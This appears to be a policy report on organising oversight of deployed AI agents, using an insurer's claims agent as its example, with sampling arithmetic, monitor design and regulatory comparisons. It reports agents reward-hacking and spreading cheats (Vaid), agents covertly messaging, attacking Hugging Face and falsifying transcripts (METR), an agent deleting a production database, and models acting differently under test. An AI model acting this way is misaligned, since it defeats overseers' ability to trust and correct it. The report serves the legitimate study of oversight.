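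Most EU duties on deployers of high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, gives a later date, August 2, 2028, for AI embedded in products. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, accordingly describes the Act as applying in part and taking full effect in 2028.

Two narrower rules that started to apply on December 2, 2026 have little to do with whether an insurer's AI pays the right amount. One bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The other requires developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). It applies to systems that were on the market before August 2.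 Newer systems have had to comply since August.

The claims agent may stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2027, but the rules would cover an AI system that the same insurer used to price life insurance. The table sorts some of the requirements in the Act and three other sources by what a company needs to meet them: a document, a process or a measured result. A document can exist whether or not anyone looks at the system. A process is work that staff have to do. A measured result is a figure about what the system did that someone else could recalculate.

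| Source | Demand | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use (certain deployers only) | Document |
| EU AI Act | Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Document, though it records behaviour |
| EU AI Act | Have competent people oversee the system, monitor it and suspend it if it presents a risk | Process |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents | Process |
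| US Justice Department | Explain who is accountable for AI and how staff learn to use it | Document or process |
| US Justice Department | Explain how fast the company detects and corrects bad AI decisions | Measured result, if the answer includes dates |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Have an AI policy, risk assessments and a list of controls | Document |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Carry out internal audits and management reviews | Process |
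| New York City | Publish an audit comparing how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups | Measured result |

None of these EU rules requires a deployer to calculate an error rate. Developers of high-risk systems must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions, but they measure it in their own tests, not on the insurer's customers. The logs are more useful because an adjuster could use six months of them to recalculate a sample of decisions. The Act requires the insurer to keep the logs but not to do this recalculation.

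The rights assessment covers whom a system could harm, how, and what the deployer would do about it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes it as part of "deployment practice and documentation" and "far less of a red light". The blog compares the Act with EU rules against money laundering, under which banks must assess their risks, have the board approve the assessment, and then keep monitoring customers and reporting suspicious activity. A bank's assessment at least leads to daily work on actual transactions, whereas the life insurer could finish its assessment before the system had priced any policies.

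One of the July amendments may make bias a little easier to measure. Orrick reports that the amendment extends the legal basis under EU privacy law for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. Companies often can't tell whether a system treats one group worse without knowing who belongs to it, and privacy staff have had good reasons to object to collecting that information.

The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* guides prosecutors in deciding whether to charge a company and how severely to punish it. They consider whether the company designed its compliance program well, gave it enough resources and authority, and can show that it works in practice. In September 2024 the department added questions about AI. Prosecutors may ask how a company manages AI risks, what human decision-making it uses as a baseline for judging the AI, and whether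 it tests that the technology works as intended.

The most useful of the new questions is how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values, which is very close to asking whether oversight tracks the model. The insurer could answer it with the date the agent began to accept undated photographs and the date somebody stopped it, but a policy contains neither date.

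But prosecutors ask these questions only when they already suspect a crime, and most wrong payments are not crimes. They also hear the answers mainly from the company's lawyers. Soltes found broken hotlines at companies that could have described them convincingly to a prosecutor. Checking the two dates would mean looking at the agent's payment records.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. A company that wants a certificate hires an outside body to audit its policies, responsibilities and routines. The certificate applies to this management system, not to any model. The auditor expects the company to monitor and measure something, but the company decides what. An insurer could choose the rate of wrong payments or the share of staff who have completed AI training. Two insurers could both hold the certificate even if one's agent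 made twice as many errors as the other's.

The certificate gives customers some information, since a company with no list of its AI systems would struggle to get certified. But customers may easily mistake it for a statement about the AI itself. For evidence about a particular system, they would do better to ask which results the company measures and what they were last month.

The 2011 guidance for American banks came closest to a general requirement for results, but its 2026 replacement doesn't cover systems like the claims agent.

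### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to make companies publish audit results. Employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions must have had the tool independently audited within the past year, post a summary of the audit online, and notify candidates who live in the city. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

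The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. If a tool advances 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. Anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation. Unlike an AI policy or a certificate, the next audit should therefore show a change in the tool's behaviour.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required information. The investigators found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

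The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that decides its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can legally post nothing. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided that it didn't apply, or uses no such tool.

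For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the audits and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from the companies. The law also left unclear which tools it covered and who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, vendors and auditors worked out the answers among themselves. This is close to the start of Edelman's process, and it happened within about a year.

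The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply and the published figure might help someone sue. Employers with bad results therefore have the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't cover them, so the 18 published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

Enforcement did little to change this. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few applicants would know that a tool had rejected them, let alone that its audit was missing. The state auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The city had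 checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

New York's law had a clear outcome measure, so Krawiec's other two conditions may be enough to make a law fail. But the law didn't fairly test whether publishing results works, because hardly any employers published them. Short and Toffel found that companies keep their promises to police themselves mainly when regulators monitor them closely, and the city barely monitored employers. A stronger law would let the regulator decide which tools are covered and require every employer to state whether it uses one.

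### The uses of a paper trail

Documents can be useful even when they contain no results. They can establish who has to answer for a decision and create a duty that staff and customers can point to. After a failure, dated records can also show a court what the company knew and when.

The court opinions partly support this defence. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, a woman married to another employee was denied a promotion, and the company cited its policy against employing relatives together. The judge read the policy and found that her promotion would not have broken it. The company had also often ignored the policy for men whose wives worked there, and had never mentioned it to her until she complained. She won. Without a written policy, the company could have described its rule however suited the case. In the table of opinions, employees almost always won something when a judge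 examined a structure and found it inadequate.

A document can help the people it is meant to protect if someone with power compares it with what happened, and if it is specific enough for that comparison to reveal a violation. If the insurer promises that adjusters will recalculate fifty payments a week, a customer's lawyer can request the log and count the recalculations. The lawyer could not check a general commitment to responsible AI this way, and a cautious legal department may prefer that wording because it is harder to violate.

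The defence is weakest where each person loses little. McDowell knew she had lost a promotion and had good reason to sue. A customer who receives $300 too little for a dented roof may never find out, in which case no court will compare the insurer's policy with its payments. An examiner would have to make that comparison, perhaps by choosing thirty claims at random from the agent's logs and asking an independent adjuster to recalculate them.

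## Measurements of how deployed models behave

If the claims agent got one payment in ten wrong, an adjuster who recalculated thirty random payments would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error. The chance would fall to about 1.5% for a serious error that occurred in only one claim out of 2,000. Whoever oversees the agent therefore needs a rough idea of how often it fails before deciding how many claims to check, and that rate can change from month to month.

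### Behaviour as a set of rates

How the agent handles one claim is a poor guide to how it will handle the next. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that AI systems typically give varying outputs for the same input. An agent that pays a claim correctly today might pay an identical claim wrongly tomorrow, even if nobody has changed anything. An overseer can therefore describe its behaviour only with rates, such as the share of hail claims it underpays or the share of doubtful claims it refers to an adjuster.

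Measuring one rate isn't enough, because it can improve while another gets worse. If the agent referred twice as many claims to adjusters, it would probably make fewer wrong payments, but customers would wait longer. An average can also hide a problem that affects few people. Suppose the agent handles 40,000 claims a month and makes 20 serious errors, say payments off by more than $1,000. That is one error in 2,000 claims. But if all 20 were among 400 claims written by customers who had trouble with English, the rate for that group would be one in 20.

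These rates depend on the model, the vendor's updates, the insurer's instructions to the agent, the documents and tools the agent uses, the people who submit claims, and any other AI agents it works with. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that AI tools played a direct part in only one of them, in which an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The claims agent could similarly start underpaying if nobody updated the list of labour prices it consults. It could also make more errors if repair shops discovered that it accepts undated photographs and sent more of them.

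### What an approval covers

At best, a review before launch measures these rates for one version of the agent, with one set of instructions, on one set of test cases. Fewer than half of the organizations that the American Arbitration Association surveyed reported monitoring their systems after launch. Rao and colleagues note that even rigorous tests don't always predict how a model performs in real use. Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use, and may behave differently in each.

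Some approval processes give almost no weight to how a product behaves. Ontario's government approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, programs that write a doctor's notes from a conversation with a patient. The province's auditor general later reviewed tests in which each vendor's product wrote up two simulated conversations. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* reports that all 20 had problems with at least one conversation. Nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something incorrectly, and 17 missed key details.

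Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find* reports that the accuracy of the notes made up only 4% of a vendor's approval score, while a presence in Ontario counted for as much as 30%. Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* adds that the purchasing agency relied on what vendors reported about themselves. More than 5,000 doctors have joined the program, though nobody has reported harm to a patient. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) points out that the findings cover tools in use through summer 2025, so the products may have improved since then. They may also have become worse in some respect, and the approval would not reflect either change.

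Even a good test can stop predicting an agent's behaviour when the agent's surroundings change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents running on the same model in teams with a shared record of their code, which labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

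One sentence in the instructions seems to have had a large effect. Of 68 agents told that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 cheated without having seen anyone else's work. Of 68 agents that weren't told this, four cheated. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the first group worked alone and the second in teams. Someone at the insurer could easily add a similar sentence to the claims agent's instructions, for example that payments go out the same day if they pass the automatic checks. Few companies would treat that change as a new system that needs approval.

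Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six others, and planted one cheater in each. On the first problem, 11% of the agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the figure after three rounds was 12%.

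These results may not carry over to insurance claims. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule once it moved on to a second problem. Still, a reviewer who tested these agents one at a time would have measured a cheating rate of 7% and approved a system that cheats far more often in a team. The insurer should test its agents together if they can read how other agents settled earlier claims.

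According to minutes from the NAIC (2026), a speaker told insurance regulators in August that one agent's error can trigger others and move through a workflow before a person can intervene.

OpenAI had a much more serious surprise in July 2026, though as a developer evaluating agents rather than as a company using software it had bought. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how their tasks were automatically scored. Someone who had read only the evaluation's design would have concluded that the agents couldn't cooperate.

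### How many claims to check

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants mostly wondered what to monitor when they discussed compliance, but were more concerned with how to monitor when they discussed whether a system still works as intended. For the claims agent, how to monitor can partly be worked out with arithmetic.

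Call the error rate *p* and the number of claims that adjusters check *n*. The chance that one random claim is free of serious error is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The adjusters will therefore find at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a serious error in one of every 2,000 claims, checking 50 claims gives about a 2.5% chance of finding one. To reach 95%, adjusters would have to check roughly 6,000 claims, or 15% of the month's total. At ten minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or about six people working full time for the month. If the insurer's policy requires 50 checks a week, adjusters could follow it for a year and still have a 27% chance of never finding a serious error.

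Finding no errors in a sample is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If adjusters check 50 claims, they have a one in twenty chance of finding nothing wrong even if the true error rate is almost 6%, which would mean more than 2,300 wrong payments a month. A report to the board that "reviewers found no errors" is hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of claims checked.

Adjusters need to find more than one error to notice a change in the error rate. In a sample of 6,000 claims, they would expect three serious errors at the original rate and nine if the rate tripled, a difference they could probably detect. In a sample of 50, they would almost always find none at either rate.

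The formula assumes that adjusters choose claims at random and recognize an error when they see one. If the review form has no question about dates, a sample of 6,000 claims is no better than a sample of 50 for finding undated photographs. If a supervisor picks the claims, the sample may contain mostly simple ones that the agent rarely gets wrong.

Small samples are good for catching common mistakes. In the Ontario tests, two conversations per vendor were enough to show that the scribes had a problem. If the claims agent omitted labour costs from one payment in ten, fifty checks would include at least one such payment 99.5% of the time. So the insurer should keep its weekly review, but it needs another way to catch the rare errors that the review misses.

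### What an automatic monitor adds

The usual addition is an automatic monitor, a program (possibly an AI model itself) that reads every claim and flags the ones that look wrong. Suppose the insurer's monitor catches 80% of serious errors and wrongly flags 0.5% of sound claims. Sound claims outnumber wrong ones by about 2,000 to one, so in a normal month the monitor catches 16 of the 20 errors but also flags about 200 sound claims. Staff get about 216 alerts, and only about 7% of them point to real errors.

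If they have time to check 60 of these alerts, chosen at random, they will find about four errors. Checking 60 random claims instead would turn up at least one error in only about 3% of months.

Now let something change. The table compares a normal month with three others.

| Month | Claims | Serious errors | Alerts | Real errors among the alerts | Errors found in 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
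| Normal | 40,000 | 20 | 216 | 16 | About 4 |
| The error rate triples | 40,000 | 60 | 248 | 48 | About 12 |
| A hailstorm brings 15% more claims, with the usual error rate | 46,000 | 23 | 248 | 18 | About 4 |
| The agent makes 40 extra errors of a kind the monitor can't recognize | 40,000 | 60 | 216 | 16 | About 4 |

When the error rate triples, the number of alerts rises by only 15%, because nearly all of them were already false. A manager tracking only the number of alerts might not notice the rise, or might blame bad weather, since a hailstorm would produce the same number. People checking the alerts would find 12 errors instead of four, a jump that chance alone would very rarely cause. An insurer that counts its monitor's alerts without having anyone investigate a random sample of them will therefore learn little about changes in the agent's behaviour.

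Staff can also use the checks to estimate the total number of errors. In the second month, 12 of the 60 alerts they checked were real, or 20%. At that rate, about 50 of the month's 248 alerts were real errors. Since the monitor catches 80% of errors, the agent probably made about 62. The true number was 60. The same calculation for the normal month gives 18, close to the true 20.

The estimate depends on knowing that the monitor catches 80%. In the last row of the table, it no longer does, because the vendor's new model starts accepting undated photographs and the monitor wasn't built to look for them. Errors triple, but the alerts and the results of the checks stay the same.

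Vaid's study guarded against this by having AI models check its cheat detector. They examined all the flagged work and a random 10% of the rest, without knowing which experimental condition the code came from. In the first experiment, only 78% of the flags were correct. After Vaid revised the detector, more than 99% were.

Copying this at the insurer would mean reading almost 4,000 unflagged claims a month, roughly the work of four full-time adjusters. In the last month of the table, those adjusters would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 44 errors the monitor missed. Testing the monitor with planted errors would be cheaper, although staff can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. They should repeat the test after every update to the agent or the monitor.

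The monitor also needs records that the agent can't alter. In the OpenAI case, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. For example, a bank's record of a $1,400 payment is stronger evidence than the agent's own note that it paid.

Human attention may be the hardest part to maintain. Someone who has dismissed 56 of the last 60 alerts as false may start to dismiss them without reading the claim. The count of confirmed errors would then fall, and the agent would seem to be improving. More careful checking can raise the count, as it can with security breaches. Comparisons between months are therefore useful only if staff check about as many alerts, in about the same way, each month.

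### A test of tracking

Finding 12 errors instead of four does no good if nobody acts on them. One participant in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". A company can test whether it has a working plan by deliberately introducing an anomaly for its overseers to detect.

The test is to introduce a known, harmless change in the agent's behaviour without telling the overseers, then measure how long it takes to appear in their records and how long they take to make a decision because of it. They might question the vendor, lower the payment limit or send certain claims back to adjusters. If the change neither appears in their records nor leads to a decision, the oversight doesn't track that kind of change.

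At the insurer, an internal auditor could have the agent add one dollar to a random 1% of payments. That would cost about $400 a month, and no customer would lose money. Adjusters who recalculate fifty random payments a week would have about a 40% chance of finding an extra dollar in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks. The chance that their samples would include none of the altered payments in three months is less than one in 500. If the log still had no discrepancies by then, the auditor could fairly conclude that adjusters were skipping the reviews or weren't comparing the amounts.

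The auditor should write down beforehand what counts as a response. An adjuster might notice the extra dollar and reasonably decide that it doesn't matter, so a note in the log and a question to the vendor would be enough, and claims should still be paid. The change should also be left off the ordinary list of software updates, or the test will only show that the overseers read the list.

A team that reports a problem every week would pass this test without tracking anything. The auditor could rule that out by choosing the starting date at random and counting how often the overseers report a change in the weeks before it. Ideally, they would report few changes before that date and one soon after.

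The two delays suggest different fixes. If the records take two months to change, the insurer needs more checks or a better monitor. If they change within a week but the decision takes two months, more measurement won't help, because the overseers probably lack authority or have to wait for a committee. The insurer can calculate the harm from each month of delay. When the serious error rate triples, the agent makes 40 more serious errors a month, so a two-month delay means about 80 more customers with badly wrong payments.

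This method suits errors that build up over time, but it helps little when one action does all the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how an agent misinterpreted a routine task at a rental management company and caused a 30-hour outage. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for any overseer to respond. The company would have needed to make it impossible beforehand for the agent to delete the backups, much as an insurer sets a payment limit before its agent starts work.

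### A football match that never took place

No one can make these measurements if the people in charge don't know that staff are using an AI system. A British police force had this problem in a case that became public in January 2026.

In October 2025, West Midlands Police wrote a report for a safety advisory group, a local body that advises on large public events. The report concerned an upcoming match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club. It stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham in November 2023. That match never took place, as the chief inspector of constabulary told the home secretary in a letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

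The force's chief constable told the inspectors that his staff had not used AI to prepare the report, and he repeated this to a parliamentary committee on January 6, 2026. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that the chief constable later acknowledged in a letter to MPs that Copilot was the source. When he denied that AI had been used, he may have believed what colleagues had told him.

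Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report, including the AI error that attracted a lot of attention. The other seven concerned an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and people could have introduced them without software. Eight days before it received this report, the advisory group had already recommended admitting no Maccabi fans, so the invented match was probably not the main reason for the ban.

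The force had people whose job included checking such material. Cooke found that some of the report's contents had not passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer responsible for intelligence on the match did not help prepare the report. This resembles policy-practice decoupling, since the check existed and staff bypassed it.

A single invented match can't show how often Copilot makes things up. The case shows more about the force's leadership, who would have given Parliament the same assurance if Copilot had invented ten matches. Participants in the NIST workshops described a similar difficulty at companies, where staff may use AI services through personal accounts even when they have approved tools. For example, an insurer could monitor its claims agent carefully without learning that an adjuster asks a chatbot to summarise difficult files.

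### The limits of a deployer's view

Even when a deployer knows which systems it uses, it can't see inside them. Rao and colleagues list a lack of direct visibility into the model, including its underlying data, components and reasoning, as a gap in monitoring. The insurer may not know that the vendor has replaced the model. The model's developer can study the internals, but it doesn't know how the model handles hail claims unless a customer tells it. The vendor between them may have only partial information about the model's internals and how it handles claims.

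The insurer can count wrong payments without seeing the model's internals, but to explain the errors it needs access to those internals or help from someone who has it. If serious errors triple in March, the model's history might show that the developer replaced the model on March 3, and tests by the vendor might show which types of claim the new version handles badly. Without such access or help, the insurer may have to either switch the agent off or wait to see whether errors fall in April.

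Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reminded firms in November that they and their senior managers are still responsible for meeting their regulatory obligations when they use AI agents.

Contracts can supply some of the missing information. In *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, Goryachev (2026) writes that corporate buyers now ask vendors for audit trails, a way to shut the agent down, and advance notice of model changes. Goryachev, a commentator, gives no figures on how many buyers get these terms. According to an insurance industry report he cites, standard contracts cap the vendor's damages at 12 months of fees. A serious fault could easily cost the insurer more than that, so the right to early information may be worth more than the right to compensation.

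Advance notice is most useful if the insurer can test the new version before it handles real claims. The insurer could keep a set of 500 settled claims for which adjusters have agreed on the right payment, and run them through both versions. If ten of those claims had undated photographs, the test would reveal the new model's tendency to accept them. But 500 claims are too few to reveal a change in rare errors. At a rate of one serious error per 2,000 claims, the old version would average 0.25 serious errors on the set, and a version with three times that rate would average 0.75. The insurer could improve its chances of detecting such a change by filling the set with difficult claims and adding every claim on which it finds a serious error in use. It would still need to monitor the new version after the switch.

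Outside evaluators can see more than a contract usually provides, but mostly when a developer lets them. OpenAI gave two METR employees and a researcher from another organization six days on its premises, instead of the planned two, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and provided a broader set of transcripts after they described the gaps in the first one. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes this.

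That access gave METR so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. An insurer with a few hundred wrong payments is unlikely to get a comparable investigation from a developer that may have thousands of business customers.

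Insurance regulators may have more influence, because they can see the same product at several companies. Twelve US states, including Colorado and Wisconsin, planned to try out the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool between March and September 2026, according to McGinnis Lochridge's *The Silent Line*. The tool covers model validation, vendor management and governance structure. If examiners used it to collect error rates, and three insurers with the same vendor all reported a jump in March, the regulator could ask the vendor what changed that month.

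## The possible placements compared

When a company picks a department for AI oversight, it partly decides whether the same people will have both the time to count wrong payments and the authority to lower a payment limit. The evidence from banks, courts, compliance departments and security teams suggests six things to look for.

### Six criteria

The overseer needs access to logs of individual decisions that someone can recalculate. Auditors of New York's hiring tools struggled to get such data from companies. METR could describe what OpenAI's agents did because it had their transcripts.

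Access to the records is of little use to people who can't interpret them. In the interview studies, practitioners ran fairness measures that they didn't understand. For overseeing the claims agent, the skill in short supply may be an adjuster's, since an engineer can read every line of a log without knowing that a roof repair should include labour.

JPMorgan's loss is the clearest argument for giving overseers the authority to stop a system, because the bank's own records showed the danger but the traders kept trading.

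The evidence for making overseers independent of the people who profit from the system is weaker. JPMorgan's managers often raised the limits that traders had broken, and the companies that Crilly and colleagues found to be faking social responsibility had all assigned that work to their communications or corporate relations departments. But nobody has shown that an independent overseer catches more AI errors, and people who are separate from an operation tend to know less about it.

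With feedback from outcomes, the overseer eventually learns whether a decision was right. Kalev and colleagues studied diversity committees and staff who worked on a figure that employers had to report every year, and this annual reporting probably helped them.

The overseer also needs a reason to report bad news. Hospitals with more security tools recorded more breaches, perhaps because they found more of them. If a company judges its overseer by the number of incidents recorded, the overseer can improve its score by searching less thoroughly.

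Speed isn't a separate criterion because it mostly follows from access and authority.

### An inspection of two AI offices

The most direct evidence on placement comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how clinical staff used two general-purpose chat tools, one that the VA built and one from Microsoft.

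A central AI institute within the VA's health administration and the chief AI officer's team in the IT department coordinated AI for health care, without any formal relationship between them. Both helped staff use the tools through tip sheets, presentations and online forums. In one app, staff had shared 135 prompts (the instructions they give a chat tool), of which 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes about patients.

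The VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and did not classify them as "high-impact". They did classify an AI scribe that way, so it had to be tested before launch and monitored afterwards. The chat tools had no such safeguards, although a doctor could use them to produce a similar note.

A separate patient safety centre knew much more about harm. Its reporting system receives about 180,000 reports of errors and near misses a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and the VA couldn't tell which patient records AI had helped to write. The inspectors cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which the hallucination rate was 1.5% and 44% of the hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The centre's AI specialist had tried to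 contact the office above the institute and got one meeting.

One AI leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". After the VA Office of Inspector General published a warning in January 2026, the AI leaders gave the patient safety centre a seat on an AI subcommittee, and the centre planned to add AI to the reporting form.

This evidence comes from one government agency, and the inspectors didn't measure how often the chat tools were wrong. But they showed that two offices with AI expertise could promote a tool for months without hearing from the people who collect reports of harm.

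### Grades for each placement

The table shows grades for each department as companies usually set it up, using the claims agent as the example. "Product teams" means the claims department and its engineers, who run the agent. Grades marked D rest on direct evidence about AI oversight, those marked P on a parallel from another field, and those marked R on reasoning alone.

| Placement | Access to logs | Skill to read them | Authority to stop | Independence | Feedback from outcomes | Reason to report bad news |
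|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Medium (P) | Weak (R) | Strong (R) | Medium (P) | Medium (P) | Medium (P) |
| Compliance or legal | Weak (R) | Weak (R) | Medium (R) | Medium (P) | Weak (P) | Weak (R) |
| CIO's department | Medium (D) | Medium (R) | Strong (R) | Weak (D) | Weak (D) | Weak (R) |
| Enterprise risk with independent model validation | Medium (P) | Strong (P) | Medium (P) | Strong (P) | Strong (P) | Medium (P) |
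| Central AI office | Weak (D) | Medium (D) | Medium (D) | Weak (D) | Weak (D) | Weak (R) |
| Product teams | Strong (R) | Strong (R) | Strong (R) | Weak (D) | Medium (R) | Weak (D) |
| Internal audit | Strong (D) | Weak (R) | Weak (D) | Strong (P) | Weak (P) | Strong (D) |
| Board committee | Weak (P) | Weak (P) | Strong (R) | Medium (P) | Weak (P) | Medium (R) |

Only 13 of the 48 grades rest on direct evidence, and 10 of those come from the VA inspection. Adding up the grades in a row would also be misleading, because one weak grade can cancel several strong ones, as the lack of authority did at JPMorgan.

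Security staff can cut off an account at any hour, but they wouldn't know what a correct payment looks like. Most chief information security officers report into IT, which limits their independence. Compliance and legal staff mostly see what other departments send them. Soltes's test calls showed that a compliance channel can stop working without anyone at the company noticing. Lawyers may also not want a record of how many underpayments there were.

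The CIO's department runs the software and can switch it off, but it often chose the software too, which gives it a conflict of interest. A central AI office has a similar conflict if it is expected to spread AI, as the VA's institute was. In Frimpong and Botchey's survey, the authority of central AI offices ranges from a veto to mere paperwork.

Enterprise risk has no weak grade, but all six of its grades are based on parallels with banking and assume a well-staffed department. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, a practice that would suit the claims agent well. But a validator who has spent ten years on credit scores may not know how to test an AI agent.

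Internal auditors can ask for any record, and finding a problem reflects well on them. But they can only recommend changes, and they audit infrequently. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year and that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. A board committee can order almost anything, but it depends on others to tell it what action is needed.

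Product teams have plenty of access, skill and authority but little independence and, judging by Smith and colleagues' interviews, little reason to report bad news. Internal audit is independent and has good reason to report bad news, which is the best argument for dividing the work between departments.

### A vendor update at the insurer

Suppose the vendor updates the claims agent on March 3, and its serious errors rise from 20 to 60 a month, out of 40,000 claims. The vendor mentions the update in a release note but doesn't know about the errors. What happens next depends on which department oversees the agent and how that department usually works.

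The CIO's staff would probably learn of the update first, because they receive the release notes. They would check that the agent still runs and connects to the payment system, find that it does, and file a change record marked "successful". They might be able to restore the old version within a day, but they would have no reason to try.

A security team would see a new version number and the usual accounts making the usual payments. If asked, it could revoke the agent's permission to pay within minutes. Its file would contain the logs, which would be very useful to an adjuster, but the team would learn little from them.

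Compliance might not learn of the underpayments until enough customers complained, and many underpaid customers never would. The company might have more paperwork than under any other placement, including a policy, a risk assessment, a vendor attestation and a signed approval, but all of it would be for the version the vendor replaced in March. The compliance officer would have to ask the head of claims or the CIO to act.

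The claims department has the best chance of noticing something odd, because customers call it and adjusters know what a repair costs. Its weekly check of 50 payments wouldn't help much, because the chance of finding at least one serious error in a month of checks would rise only from about 10% to 26%, and a single error wouldn't show that the rate had changed. The head of claims could lower the payment limit the same afternoon, but might be reluctant to do so if the update also made the agent faster. The only record of that decision could be an email.

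A risk department with model validators might have staff check a sample of the automatic monitor's alerts every month. If the monitor recognized the new errors, the April check would then find about 12 real errors instead of the usual four. Only this department's report would contain the old and new error rates. The CRO would still need the power to lower the limit, or would have to persuade the head of claims to lower it.

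A central AI office would update its inventory. If other departments used the same model and reported trouble, the office could connect their problems sooner than any one department could. Without such reports, it would know only what was in the release note.

Internal auditors who had reviewed the claims department in January would not return until the following January, by which time the agent would have made about 400 extra serious errors. A board committee could learn of the problem at its next quarterly meeting if someone put it on the agenda, and the minutes would record what the directors heard.

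### Proposals for dividing the work

The best-known proposal for dividing AI oversight, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), applies the three lines model to companies that develop and deploy AI, mainly large technology firms and research labs. Research and product managers would be the first line; risk, legal and compliance teams would be the second; and internal audit would be the third.

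Schuett advised against splitting final responsibility for AI risk among several executives. He also thought a large technology company should extend its existing risk team instead of creating a separate one for AI, because a new team could make it less clear who is responsible. That counts somewhat against a central AI office.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the three lines model said their organization followed it, but companies may have adopted it mainly because their peers did. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The closest evidence he found covered only internal audit. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the survey did not measure whether risk fell.

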